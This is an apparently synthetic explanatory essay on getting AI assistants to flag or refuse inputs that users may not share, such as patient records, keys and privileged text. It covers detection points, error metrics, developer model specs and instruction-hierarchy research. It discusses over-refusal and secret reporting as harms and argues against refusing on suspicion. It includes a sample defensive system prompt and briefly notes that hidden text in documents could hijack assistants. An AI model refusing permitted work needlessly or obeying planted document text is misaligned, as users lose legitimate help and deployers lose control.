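# Making AI assistants refuse or flag inputs that users are not permitted to provide

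## What a forbidden input is and where it can be stopped

AI assistants accept whatever text and files their users give them, but many users work or study under rules about what they may share. Hospitals restrict patient records, software companies restrict source code, and universities restrict upcoming exam questions. People often break these rules. ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* reports that the security firm Netskope counts 223 incidents a month at the average organisation. One remedy is for the assistant, or software around it, to detect such material and either flag it, by telling the user or an administrator that it may be forbidden, or refuse to process it.

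In autumn 2025 the Dutch city of Eindhoven discovered that its staff had been uploading personal data about residents and colleagues to public AI websites, including ChatGPT. Illingworth recounts the case in *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?*, drawing on reports by the regional broadcaster Omroep Brabant and the national broadcaster NOS. Most of the data came from care and support departments, and it included files under the Dutch Youth Act, internal reports and CVs. The council found the uploads by checking a sample of its outgoing data traffic. On 23 October 2025 it reported the leak to the Dutch data protection authority and banned staff from using public AI websites.

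At first the council could not establish how much staff had uploaded. NOS later reported more than 1,000 documents in a single month. Lintermans, whose firm sells AI training, writes in *Privacy and LLMs* that the sample ran from 23 September to 23 October. Nobody could reconstruct the earlier uploads, so the council could not inform the affected people personally. It asked OpenAI to delete the files, but OpenAI had not confirmed the deletion when NOS reported on the case in June 2026. Staff could still use Copilot, but only inside the council's secured environment. The employment lawyer Westhoeve (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, attributes the uploads to ignorance and convenience, not malice. The council did have a written data protection framework, published in September 2025, the month the sample begins (Gemeente Eindhoven, 2025).

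### Permission to see, permission to share

A forbidden input is data that a rule forbids the user to give to a particular AI system, even if the user may lawfully see it. The institution is the body whose rule it is, such as an employer, a school or a government agency.

A hospital's access controls limit who can open each patient's record. Suppose they correctly let a ward nurse open a record that the nurse needs for the job. The nurse then copies the discharge letter into a public chatbot and asks for a version in plain language. The access controls don't cover that second step, which gives the patient's information to a company with no part in the patient's care.

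Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches* describes an employee of a medical practice who entered patients' medical data into an AI chatbot against the practice's rules. The Dutch regulator called such sharing a major violation of the patients' privacy. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog warns firms that use AI chatbots* (2024) describes a family doctor's assistant whose entries ended up on the technology company's servers, where the company could use them to train its software.

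Objecting to a forbidden input differs from the refusals that AI companies already train into their models. When someone asks for instructions to build a weapon, the problem is clear from the request itself. The nurse's request is harmless, and so is the letter, which a colleague on the ward could read without anyone minding. The problem is the combination of this text, this person and this system, and whatever does the checking may have information about only one of the three.

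An organisation's policy can determine whether an input counts as a data breach. The Dutch regulator treats it as a breach when staff enter personal data into a chatbot on their own initiative, against what they agreed with their employer. Use that is part of the organisation's policy is not a breach, as Computable reports. Security Management's *AI waarschuwt voor datalekken bij gebruik AI-chatbot*, which covers the same warning, adds that the law often prohibits such use anyway. In *Caution* (2024), the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warns that the companies offering the chatbots could gain unauthorised access to the data.

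Institutions also forbid more than the law does. UWV, the Dutch agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits, tells its staff never to share data traceable to a person or legal entity, so even a company's name can be forbidden there, although privacy law mainly protects people. Leiden University's *Be aware of the risks of using chatbots like ChatGPT* (2024) tells staff not to enter personal data, or any university information that isn't already public, into outside chatbots. Read literally, that covers an unpublished agenda for a routine committee meeting. A check that looks only for names and phone numbers would enforce only a small part of either rule.

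### The same text in two accounts

Suppose the nurse's hospital has bought an assistant from the company that runs the public chatbot. Pasting the letter may be forbidden in one account and allowed in the other, even if the letter, the model and the web address are the same, because the company is permitted to do different things with the text afterwards.

Illingworth describes the terms as of December 2026. OpenAI may train its models on what users enter in a personal ChatGPT account unless they switch that off, but it does not train on inputs to its Business, Enterprise and Edu versions by default. Anthropic trains on personal Claude chats when the user's training setting is on, and can keep the data for up to five years. When the setting is off, it keeps the chats for 30 days. It does not train on Claude for Work data by default. Google has human reviewers read a subset of chats in the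 personal Gemini app and keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years, but it promises organisations on Google Workspace that no person will review their content without permission.

Institutions write their rules around this divide. Groningen, another Dutch city, uses only the more heavily secured Enterprise edition of Copilot, according to Gemeente Groningen's *Waar moet de gemeente op letten bij het inzetten van generatieve AI*. But a contract alone does not settle which inputs are allowed. IBD (2025), the information security service for Dutch municipalities, summarised a privacy assessment of Microsoft Copilot that the central government had commissioned. The assessors found it unclear how far Copilot's processing complied with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Even in a contracted account, Illingworth notes, Microsoft stores both the prompt and Copilot's answer, and the organisation's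 administrators can search them. A hospital might reasonably allow such a tool for staff rotas but not for patient records.

### What institutions forbid

Personal data is the most familiar kind of forbidden input. Much of it is personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, addresses, phone numbers and identity numbers. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man advises organisations to define categories of data that staff must never enter, such as credentials, customers' PII and sensitive casework. Here, "secret" means a credential such as a password or an API key (the string a program presents to access a service). Developers often paste secrets without noticing, inside a log or configuration file they want help with.

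Source code became a well-known concern in 2023, when Samsung engineers uploaded code and confidential company documents to ChatGPT. The OECD's *Samsung Data Leak Caused by Employee Use of Generative AI Tools* (2026) records the incident. Legally privileged text is another concern. Privilege protects communications between lawyer and client from disclosure to an opponent or prosecutor, and a client who discloses the text may lose that protection. In *One prompt can cost you privilege*, the law firm CMS therefore advises organisations to forbid all staff, not only the legal department, from using ChatGPT and similar tools to draft or discuss communications with external lawyers.

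| Kind of input | Who forbids it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Personal and health data | Legislators; hospitals, councils and other employers | An outside company gains access to facts about people who had no say in it |
| Client confidences | Law firms, legal departments, professional bodies | Disclosure can breach a duty to the client and cost the client privilege |
| Secrets and source code | Employers, and customers through their contracts | Whoever holds a key can use it; code may be a trade secret |
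| Classified or export-controlled material | Governments | Only approved people and systems may hold classified text; sending controlled technical data abroad can count as an export |
| Unpublished manuscripts | Journals and research funders, which bind peer reviewers | The author shared the work in confidence |
| Live exam questions | Universities and exam boards | A question that leaks before the exam no longer measures anything |

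An API key is recognizable wherever it appears, but checks for the inputs in the lower half of the table usually require information that the text does not contain. An exam question looks like any other question, and it may be fine to paste once the exam is over. A manuscript may likewise be fine to paste once the journal has published it.

### Four places to check one message

The nurse pastes the discharge letter into a chatbot on a hospital computer. A check can be placed at any of four points between the paste and the chatbot's answer, and each later check can prevent less than the one before it.

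**The user's device.** The letter is still on the hospital's own machine. A browser extension can inspect the text box, and so can data loss prevention (DLP) software, which inspects data in use or leaving an organisation and warns, blocks or logs. If either one blocks the paste, no outsider has received anything, and the nurse can remove the name and patient number and try again. Chat windows commonly upload an attached file as soon as the user drops it in, so a check that waits for the Enter key comes too late for attachments. The hospital can install software on its own computers but usually not on the nurse's phone.

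The letter next crosses the **hospital's network**. A proxy, a server that all outgoing web traffic passes through, can block whole sites or inspect what people send to them. Chatbot sites encrypt their traffic, so the hospital has to decrypt it before inspecting it. If the proxy holds the message until the inspection is done, a block still prevents any outside disclosure. If the hospital only samples traffic and reviews it later, the chatbot company already has the letter. This happened in Eindhoven, where sampling found the leak and led to the ban but could not retrieve any of the documents. It is also hard for the hospital to distinguish the nurse's personal account from its contracted one at the network level when both use the same web address.

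**A filter in front of the model.** A detector, which is a program or small model that marks sensitive data in text, sits between the chat window and the assistant. What it can prevent depends on who runs it. If the hospital runs the filter on its own servers, it can send on only what passes. It can also replace the patient's name with a placeholder before sending the letter, as the Isle of Man centre recommends, and the model can still put the letter into plain language. If the provider, the company that trains or hosts the model, runs the filter on its servers, it receives the letter before the filter starts. The filter can still keep the letter away from the model and, if the provider designs it that way, out of the stored chat history. In both cases, a log that keeps a copy of every blocked letter creates a new collection of the data the rule protects, which is why the Isle of Man centre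 warns about logs.

**The model itself.** By the time the model reads the letter, the provider's servers already hold all of it. Refusing doesn't undo that, and Eindhoven's unanswered deletion request suggests how hard it is to undo by other means. The model can still help stop the letter from going further. An essay published by the OECD describes how prompts move on into cloud storage, fine-tuning pipelines (further training of a model on new data) and third-party plugins, with each step adding exposure. The model can't control what the provider stores, but it can decline to pass the letter to a plugin and leave the patient's name out of a document that the nurse is about to circulate. It can also warn the nurse immediately. A warning on the first letter might have kept a ward from sending the next forty, and the hospital would have heard of the problem that day instead of at the end of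 a month's sampling.

The model's one advantage over the earlier checks is that it processes the whole conversation and can take account of what the text means. To use that advantage, it must be given the rule. The deployer, whoever configures the assistant for its users, can supply the rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's messages. The deployer of the hospital's contracted assistant is the hospital or its software vendor, but for the nurse's personal account it is the chatbot company, and nobody has given that model the hospital's rule. So it is easiest to get the model to object in the contracted account, where the disclosure does the least damage, and hardest in the personal one.

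If the hospital runs a model on its own hardware, the letter doesn't reach an outside company. A check in the model can then enforce a finer rule, for example that this assistant may handle rotas and purchasing but not patient records.

### Counting what a check gets right

A check at any of the four places will make two kinds of mistakes. A miss, or false negative, is a forbidden input that the check fails to detect. A false alarm, or false positive, is a permitted input that the check flags or refuses. In an invented example, hospital staff send 1,000 messages in a week, 50 of which contain forbidden inputs.

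| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Permitted | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of forbidden inputs that the check catches (40 of 50, or 80%). Precision is the share of flags that are correct (40 of 78, or about 51%). The false-positive rate is the share of permitted inputs that the check flags (38 of 950, or 4%).

The last two figures describe the same 38 false alarms. A vendor can truthfully advertise that the check leaves 96% of permitted messages alone, while an administrator who reviews the flags finds that nearly half are wrong. This happens because permitted messages outnumber forbidden ones by 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging just 4% of them produces almost as many false alarms as correct flags.

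Researchers often fold precision and recall into a single score, F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the table, F1 is 0.625. Because F1 is a harmonic mean, it stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a check can't score well just by flagging everything. A check that flagged all 1,000 messages would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%. The ordinary average of those is 0.525, but F1 is below 0.1. However, F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, and a hospital may well fear one leaked record more than a dozen needless warnings. F1 also leaves out the 912 permitted messages that went through without a warning, which make up most of what the staff experience.

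A detector's measured recall also depends on whether the tester counts items or messages. Suppose the nurse's letter contains a name, a birth date and a patient number, and the detector marks the first two. Its recall by item is 67%. Its recall by message is 100% if one mark is enough to stop the letter, but zero if the filter masks what it finds and sends the rest, including the patient number, to the model.

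Recall is the hardest of these figures to measure from an institution's own traffic, because it requires knowing how many forbidden inputs were missed. The thousand or so documents found in Eindhoven don't give a recall figure, because the total number is unknown. Testers therefore usually build a set of messages they have already labeled as forbidden or permitted, and their results are only reliable if that set resembles what people really paste.

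## Deciding whether the assistant should object at all

The case for an assistant that objects to forbidden inputs has four premises:

1. Users are often unaware that a rule forbids what they are pasting.
2. The assistant processes the text anyway, so checking it exposes nothing more.
3. A prompt objection limits further disclosure.
4. The deployer has the authority to limit what the assistant accepts.

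If all four hold, an objection has little downside, prevents some harm, and was requested by someone entitled to ask for it. But each holds only in some deployments.

### Testing the premises

There is little evidence that users don't know the rules. Westhoeve attributed the Eindhoven uploads to ignorance and convenience. A warning would inform a care worker who has never seen the council's framework, but not a colleague who knows the framework and uploads the file anyway because the approved route takes an hour. One lawyer's reading of one case can't show how common each kind of user is. Users can also know the rule but fail to notice what is in the text. A developer who is strict about secrets may still overlook an API key on line 340 of a log file. An objection is most useful in this situation, because the developer already wants to follow the rule and just doesn't know the key is there.

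The assistant does process the text anyway, as long as it fits within what the model can see. OpenAI (2025) explains in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, that ChatGPT drops part of a conversation that grows too long, and that users may not know which parts the model can still see. The assistant won't notice a key in a dropped part. The second premise also supports only telling the user about a possible violation, not reporting the user to someone else. If the assistant alerts an administrator that the discharge letter may be forbidden, instead of telling only the nurse, another person learns what the nurse did and perhaps what the letter contains.

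An objection prevents the most further disclosure when the user would otherwise have pasted the material again, and very little when someone pastes a single paragraph once into an account without plugins. It also matters less in an account covered by a contract. According to Microsoft's *How is my organization’s data protected*, the company counts business customers' prompts as Customer Data, which it processes under its existing privacy and contractual commitments.

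A deployer can have authority over the model, which comes from the provider, and authority over the user, which comes from an employment contract, a professional code or the law. A hospital that configures its own assistant has both. A vendor that configures a note-taking product for 300 clinics has authority over the model but not over the nurses, so it should enforce only the rules that the clinics have given it. When a nurse uses a personal account, the hospital can discipline the nurse but can't instruct the model.

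The argument also needs a premise that the list leaves out, which is that the assistant can separate forbidden inputs from permitted ones well enough. How well depends on what it does with its suspicion. Let *p* be the probability that an input is forbidden. A warning is better than silence when

*p* × (benefit of warning about a forbidden input) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a needless warning).

As an invented example, suppose a hospital counts a needless warning as 1 unit of harm, a needless refusal as 10, and the benefit of stopping a leak as 20. If users heed half of all warnings, a warning about a forbidden input prevents 10 units of harm on average, so warning is worthwhile when *p*, the probability that the input is forbidden, exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Suppose a refusal always stops the leak. Compared with a warning, refusing then gains 10 units when the input is forbidden and loses 9 when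 it is permitted, so refusing is better only when *p* exceeds 9/19, or about 47%. Between 9% and 47%, the assistant should warn the user and let them decide. Many real cases probably fall in that range.

### What the developers' documents permit

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published a document on how their models should treat instructions from different people.

OpenAI released the current version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the text with the previous version and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. If a hospital builds an assistant on OpenAI's API, a rule in the assistant's system prompt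 therefore outranks anything a nurse types.

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI promised developers "broad latitude" because, it said, developers who restrict their users too much will do worse in an open market. This reasoning suits a shopping app better than a hospital. The nurse didn't choose the hospital's assistant, so the hospital loses no customers by restricting it. But the nurse could stop using it and switch to a personal account.

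OpenAI's privacy rules are mostly about what the model reveals. Mowshowitz reports that the new version, in explaining the rules that nobody can override, puts more emphasis on preventing the model from "exposing private personal information or violating applicable laws," which he considers a mistake. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes a new example in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing a restaurant. ChatGPT should leave out the pregnancy that the user mentioned in another conversation. This case is easy because the message doesn't need to mention the pregnancy. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give no guidance for hard cases.

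The nurse's letter is harder because the user, not the model, has disclosed the information. An older Model Spec, the February 2025 version reviewed in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, did address text of this kind. It restricted the model from producing sensitive personal data but let it transform data the user had supplied, for example by translating or summarising it. By that standard the model could simply put the letter into plain language.

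In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI asks for "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", but it also limits that judgement. Mowshowitz quotes its concern that a model which privately decides what someone really wants is "risking paternalism or worse". The model should raise what the user may have overlooked and then leave the choice to the user. OpenAI also says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. An assistant fits this design if it refuses the letter because the hospital forbade it, but not if it refuses because of its own theory of medical confidentiality.

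Anthropic's counterpart for its Claude models is *Claude's Constitution*. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior" through training. They compare the deployer, whom they call the operator, to a relatively trusted employer. Claude should follow an operator's restriction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, even an unstated one, but it should still tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. It should treat instructions inside a document that a user shares as information, not orders. Privacy is one of the many values Claude should weigh, but the constitution has no specific rule for a third party whose data a user pastes in.

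Microsoft opened a public consultation on its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, describes three tiers: the code, then the operator's policies, then the user's preferences. File content has no authority by default. A model should fail its task if completing it would meaningfully violate the code, so Hennis advises organisations to tell their service desks that a refusal may be intended behaviour. The draft covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, not the other companies' models it hosts, so a council that uses a Microsoft product has to ask which model it uses. Microsoft was not yet training on the draft in September, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

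These documents rank instructions by who gives them to the model. The hospital gives the model no instructions when the nurse uses a personal account, so the rankings don't settle what the model should do with the hospital's rule in that case. The documents also describe how models are meant to behave. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, points to OpenAI's caveat that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so an institution still has to test whether the assistant it bought follows the institution's rule.

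### Five objections

The simplest argument against objecting is that the provider has already received the letter. Refusing to rewrite it also leaves the nurse without a plain-language version for the patient. But an objection can still limit later disclosures, and it can prompt the nurse to report this one if it makes clear that the provider has the letter. If the refusal implies that the letter was never sent, the nurse has no reason to report it, and the hospital may need that report to decide whether it has a data breach.

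The second problem is that the model rarely has access to the rule or the user's permissions. Software can check some permissions. For example, Microsoft built Copilot for Microsoft 365 to surface only organisational data that the user has permission to view. But the nurse is allowed to view the letter, so that check wouldn't catch the problem. The assistant would need a record of which material each person may give to which AI system, and few institutions are likely to keep one. OpenAI acknowledges that on its API the model can't even establish whether there is a user separate from the developer. Institutions can fix part of this by writing the rule into the system prompt. Where they haven't, the assistant can justifiably flag that a rule may exist, without claiming that the user has broken one, but that possibility isn't enough to justify a refusal.

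Objections can also obstruct legitimate work. Suppose a doctor uses a hospital-approved tool to draft 200 referral letters a week, each with a patient's name and diagnosis. Even a detector that recognised patient data perfectly would raise 200 false alarms a week, because the doctor is allowed to enter that data. A lawyer who reviews privileged documents in the firm's own system would have the same problem. And the person who pastes a discharge letter into a consumer chatbot may be the patient, who wants to know what the hospital found. These cases are a decisive reason not to make an assistant refuse all patient data by default. The assistant should instead object when an input breaks a rule, and deployers should be able to state what they permit as well as what they forbid.

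Some employees will see the assistant as their employer's monitor. Administrators can already search the prompts in some contracted accounts, so an objection that only the user sees adds no surveillance. An automatic report does, because it shows the administrator where to look. If an employee asks the assistant for help with a complaint to a regulator and attaches internal documents that the employer has marked confidential, a report would reveal the complaint to the employer before the regulator received it. The assistant can't promise secrecy either. Under Microsoft's draft, as Hennis describes it, models must not hide information from human auditors. OpenAI commits to making the important rules behind its models' behaviour transparent in its consumer products, but only encourages administrators of organisations' accounts to do the same. An institution that wants reports should therefore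 tell its staff, before they start using the assistant, what the assistant reports and to whom. Otherwise staff have a good reason to avoid the approved tool, which is a serious enough problem to count against objecting at all.

The last objection, about responsibility, is that users may take the assistant's silence as permission if it usually warns about forbidden inputs. In the hospital example from the previous section, silence raises the chance that a message is permitted from 95% to about 99% (912 of 922). But a nurse who relies on silence will be wrong about the other 10 messages, which are forbidden ones the check failed to recognise.

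Legal responsibility does not change. Microsoft's separate *AI Code of Conduct* for customers makes them responsible for obtaining the consents that the law requires for processing third parties' data. Hennis notes that the September draft likewise leaves legal and contractual obligations unchanged. But users can still become less careful about checking what they enter. An institution can reduce that risk by never letting the assistant say that a text contains nothing confidential, and by keeping the duty to check in its written rules.

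These arguments don't rule out every objection an assistant might make. They weigh heavily against refusing on suspicion or reporting secretly, but much less against flagging the input privately to the user or refusing under a rule the institution has written.

### Four cases

**A rule in the system prompt.** The hospital's system prompt forbids staff to enter information about identifiable patients, and the nurse pastes in the discharge letter. The assistant should refuse to process the letter, name the rule and offer to work on a version without the identifying details. All three companies rank the deployer's instruction above the user's, and the hospital has already made the decision, so the assistant isn't substituting its own judgement for the nurse's. The assistant also shouldn't pass the letter to another tool to process. Mowshowitz reports that the Model Spec has a new note against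 getting around prohibitions by delegating.

The assistant still has to interpret the rule. Mowshowitz also says the new Spec discusses at length how to follow both the letter and the spirit of instructions, and to seek clarification when they are unclear. Sharing details about an invented patient in a training exercise doesn't break a rule that protects real patients. If the nurse also asks in that message whether two of the patient's medicines interact dangerously, the assistant should answer, because it needs only the names of the medicines and withholding the answer to protect the patient's privacy would endanger the patient.

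A buyer at the hospital uploads a supplier's price list with "do not share with AI tools" printed at the top of each page. The system prompt has no rule about such documents. The model doesn't have to obey the mark, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft don't give authority to text inside documents. If models had to obey such text, anyone could control other people's assistants by hiding sentences in a web page or an email.

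But the mark is still evidence that somebody with an interest in the document didn't want an AI system to process it, and the buyer may not have noticed it. The assistant can't tell from the mark who wrote it, whether it is still in force, or whether its author meant only public chatbots, but the buyer may know or be able to find out. So the assistant should point out the mark before starting the task and wait for the buyer to confirm. The pause takes only a few seconds, and the chance that the input is forbidden is high enough to justify it. If the assistant refused outright, any document's author could use a mark to stop every reader's assistant from processing it.

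A deployer can change this. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI allows a higher-ranking instruction to give authority to quoted text. The hospital could instruct the assistant to treat such marks as binding, and an explicit rule would then cover the price list.

Suppose someone pastes a discharge letter with a name, a birth date and a diagnosis, and asks for a plain-language version. The assistant has no rule against patient data, and the letter isn't marked confidential. The sender could be a nurse without permission to share it, but also the patient, the patient's daughter, a doctor with permission or a student with a textbook example. On a personal account, the patient and the daughter are quite likely senders, and a refusal would harm them most. The assistant should do the task and leave out identifiers that the result doesn't need.

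Whether the assistant should add a note about confidentiality depends on who the user seems to be. A user who asks "What does this mean for me?" is probably a patient and doesn't need one. If the user writes "Rewrite this for my patient", they are probably a professional, and the assistant can reasonably add a sentence about checking their employer's rules. That would also fit OpenAI's value of care, which Newsroom America describes as including attention to the people affected and to professional norms. If the user uploads a spreadsheet of 400 patients, it is almost certainly not one person's own record, so the assistant should ask whether the user may share the data before doing anything with it. It should ask the same before sending even one patient's letter to an outside plugin.

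A user may claim to have permission. Suppose the nurse writes that the ward manager has approved pasting the text. The assistant can't verify this, and anyone could type it. How much weight the assistant should give the claim depends on the rule.

If the system prompt forbids patient data without exception, the assistant should keep refusing despite the nurse's claim, because the nurse's message ranks below the hospital's instruction and the ward manager may have no power to suspend it. If the system prompt names someone who can grant an exception, the assistant should refer the nurse to that person. If the rule allows exceptions, the deployer should have stated what counts as proof. Some institutions may accept the user's word and keep a record of it, while others may require a separate workspace that only approved staff can open. If the system prompt mentions exceptions but doesn't say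 what proof is required, the assistant should refer the nurse to whoever grants them rather than invent its own standard.

Without a stated rule, the assistant should accept a user's claim to have permission and continue. The nurse is better placed to judge what the hospital allows, and asking for proof would be pointless because the assistant couldn't check it. The same goes for the buyer who confirms that the supplier has agreed. Accepting the claim also leaves responsibility with the person who made it. But if the conversation contradicts the claim, as when the nurse wrote ten minutes earlier that the manager had said no, the assistant should ask what has changed.

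| Situation | Strongest defensible action | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| A rule in the system prompt forbids the input | Refuse to process it, name the rule and offer to work on a version without the forbidden data | If the rule is unclear, ask. If part of the request doesn't need the forbidden data, answer that part |
| No stated rule, but the document carries a mark against AI use | Point out the mark and wait for the user to confirm | If the deployer has made such marks binding, refuse |
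| No rule and no mark, but obvious patient data | Do the task, omit needless identifiers, and add a short note if the user seems to be a professional | If the file covers many patients or the task would send data onward, ask first |
| The user claims permission against a rule without exceptions | Refuse, and refer the user to whoever can change the rule, if the deployer has named someone | Only a new instruction from the deployer |
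| The user claims permission under a rule that allows exceptions | Accept whatever proof the deployer has specified | If the deployer has specified none, refer the user to whoever grants exceptions |
| The user claims permission and no rule is stated | Accept the claim and continue | If earlier messages contradict the claim, ask about it |

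## Writing the rule into the deployment

An assistant has the best grounds for refusing an input when its deployer has given it a rule that covers the input. But institutions write most of their rules for people. Suppose the hospital's whole policy is "Staff must not enter confidential data into AI tools." A nurse who is unsure what this means can ask the privacy officer, but an assistant given this sentence in its system prompt has to guess whether a staff rota is confidential, whether the hospital's own assistant counts as an AI tool, and whether to refuse a forbidden input or only point it out. It may guess differently from one conversation to the next.

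### From a sentence to a decision table

The hospital can remove most of the guesswork by specifying six things for each kind of input: the data class (what the text contains), the destination (which AI system receives it), the user's role, the purpose, the exceptions, and the action the software should take. The table gives an example for an invented hospital with two assistants, a general one for all staff and a separate one that doctors use to draft referral letters.

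| Data class | Destination | User role | Purpose | Exceptions | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about an identifiable patient | General assistant | All staff | Any | Invented patients in teaching material | Refuse, name the rule, offer to work without identifying details |
| Information about an identifiable patient | Referral tool | Doctors | Drafting a referral | None | Allow |
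| Passwords and API keys | Both | All staff | Any | None | Refuse, and tell the user to replace the secret |
| Reason for a named colleague's absence | General assistant | All staff | Any | The user's own absence | Flag, and offer to plan the shift without it |
| Supplier document marked against AI use | General assistant | All staff | Any | None | Point out the mark and wait for the user to confirm |
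| Anything else | General assistant | All staff | Any | None | Allow |
| Anything else | Referral tool | Doctors | Any | None | Refuse, and point to the general assistant |

The last two rows are deliberately different defaults. Allowing by default misses prohibited inputs that the table doesn't cover, while refusing by default raises false alarms on permitted ones. Staff use the general assistant for hundreds of unlisted tasks, most of them harmless, so refusing by default would make it much less useful. The referral tool has only one task, so the hospital loses little by having it refuse everything else.

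Two of the columns don't need a model at all. The hospital's login system already knows who is a doctor, so it can decide who may open the referral tool, and no assistant has to believe a user's claim about their job. Each assistant also needs only the rows for its own destination. The system prompt of the general assistant could then read:

> This assistant helps hospital staff with general work. The hospital has not approved it for patient information. Do not summarise, translate, rewrite or otherwise process information about an identifiable patient, or send it to another tool. A patient is identifiable if the text includes a name, birth date, address, phone number or patient number, or if its details together point to one person. You may process teaching material about invented patients. If a message or file contains information about an identifiable patient, tell the user that rule 4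 of the hospital's AI policy forbids it here, and offer to work on a version without identifying details. Do not repeat the information in your reply. If part of the request does not depend on who the patient is, such as a question about two medicines, answer that part. If a message contains a password or API key, do not process it, and tell the user to replace the password or key. If a message gives the reason for a named colleague's absence, point this out and offer to plan the shift without it. Users may mention their own absence. If a supplier's document is marked against AI use, point this out and wait for the user to confirm before you start. Users cannot change these rules. Refer anyone who wants an exception to the privacy officer. Allow everything that these rules do not cover.

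Several of these lines are meant to prevent specific mistakes. Without the definition of "identifiable", the model might refuse a general question about diabetes. The ban on repeating the information is there because a refusal could otherwise copy the patient's name into the reply, putting it in the chat history a second time. The prompt can't supply facts that are missing from the text, such as whether a supplier has agreed to AI use, so that rule has the model ask the user.

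### Generating the rules from documents

In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) tried to automate this work. Their system uses a language model to find the security rules in the documents that developers write when they plan an application. The model sorts each rule into one of four categories: inputs to accept, inputs to reject, correct outputs and forbidden outputs. A second model checks the sorting, and the system attaches any examples it finds in the documents. It then turns the result into a prompt for a small model that classifies each message before the assistant receives it. Security engineers can approve the prompt, edit it or send it back.

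The rule is still written in prose, but a separate model applies it. That model only classifies the message and gives a one-sentence reason. Ordinary software then allows the message, blocks it or raises an alert. In the paper's example for a human resources (HR) assistant, "Update my address on Workday" passes, but "My address is 21 Victoria St" does not.

Their most detailed prompt is for a security operations centre, the team that investigates a company's security alerts. Set side by side, many of the allowed inputs turn out to be a safe version of a disallowed one:

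| Allowed | Disallowed |
|---|---|
| Team names, and placeholders such as "user_A" | Names, email addresses, phone numbers, identity numbers |
| Web addresses without credentials | Passwords, API keys, session cookies |
| Generic computer names | Computer or file names that contain a person's real name |
| Log details without personal data | Raw memory dumps that contain personal data or secrets |
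| Redacted attachments and screenshots | Unredacted chat and email transcripts |

An institution can borrow this arrangement, because it also tells users how to fix a rejected message. Its labeling is less useful, because the prompts give the same label to a ticket containing an employee's ID and a ticket about a broken coffee machine, since the application should accept neither. The hospital would want to label them differently, because the coffee machine ticket belongs with another help desk, while the ID might have to go into an incident report.

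To score the rule extraction, security engineers wrote reference rules for the HR and security applications. The best of the four models, OpenAI's o1, found 53% of the reference rules for HR and 19% of those for security. None of the others found more than 18% in either. When o1 found an HR rule, it usually copied the wording exactly but often put the rule in the wrong category. It scored zero in both applications on inputs to reject, the category that matters most here.

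Kholkar and Ahuja then tested the finished prompts on 100 labelled inputs for each application, some of them attacks. GPT-4o classified 73% of the HR inputs and 70% of the security inputs correctly, and a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, got 66% right on both. Kholkar and Ahuja consider this good enough for a first line of defence that passes doubtful cases to a person. But accuracy combines misses and false alarms, so a hospital couldn't tell from these figures whether the classifier would leak records or obstruct the staff. At 73% accuracy, it would make 270 wrong decisions in every 1,000 messages, although ordinary traffic is probably easier to classify than a test that includes attacks.

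These models are old, and current ones would very likely do better, but there is still little reason to let them do the extraction unsupervised. A hospital's AI policy might contain twenty rules, and someone who knows the hospital can write that table in an afternoon. A model is more useful afterwards, for finding messages the table doesn't cover.

### Why the system prompt outranks the user

Chat software joins the system prompt, the user's messages and any tool results into one text, with markers that show where each part begins. The model has to be trained to give priority to the system prompt, because this format doesn't enforce it. The training follows a principle that Wallace and colleagues set out in 2024 as the instruction hierarchy, under which the model should follow a lower-priority instruction when it is compatible with the higher-priority ones and ignore it when it conflicts.

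Later researchers applied the same principle with different methods. *FocalLoRA* (2025), by Shi and colleagues, adjusts the parts of a model that respond to conflicting instructions, according to the survey in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026). The latter paper builds training examples from pairs of clashing text-processing instructions. *IH-Challenge* (2026), by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI, ranks instructions in the order system, developer, user and tool. Further training on its dataset raised GPT-5-Mini's average score from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests of the hierarchy. Guo and colleagues also warn that a model can learn to refuse too much as a shortcut to a good score, which in a hospital would mean false alarms.

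The training has worked better in some models than in others. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared eight models on conflicts between a system prompt and a user. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for some the source of the instruction made no difference. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, larger models gave the system prompt more weight. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, usually followed the user. The researchers could predict from its internal activations which side would win, and by altering those activations they raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53% on the four conflicts they tried.

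The conflicts in that study concerned formatting, wording and style, and the study leaves open whether its results carry over to rules about meaning or safety. Even so, the results should worry a hospital that runs a small open model on its own hardware to keep patient data in the building. This setup may solve the disclosure problem but leave the hospital with a model that pays no special attention to its system prompt.

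### How well the rule holds

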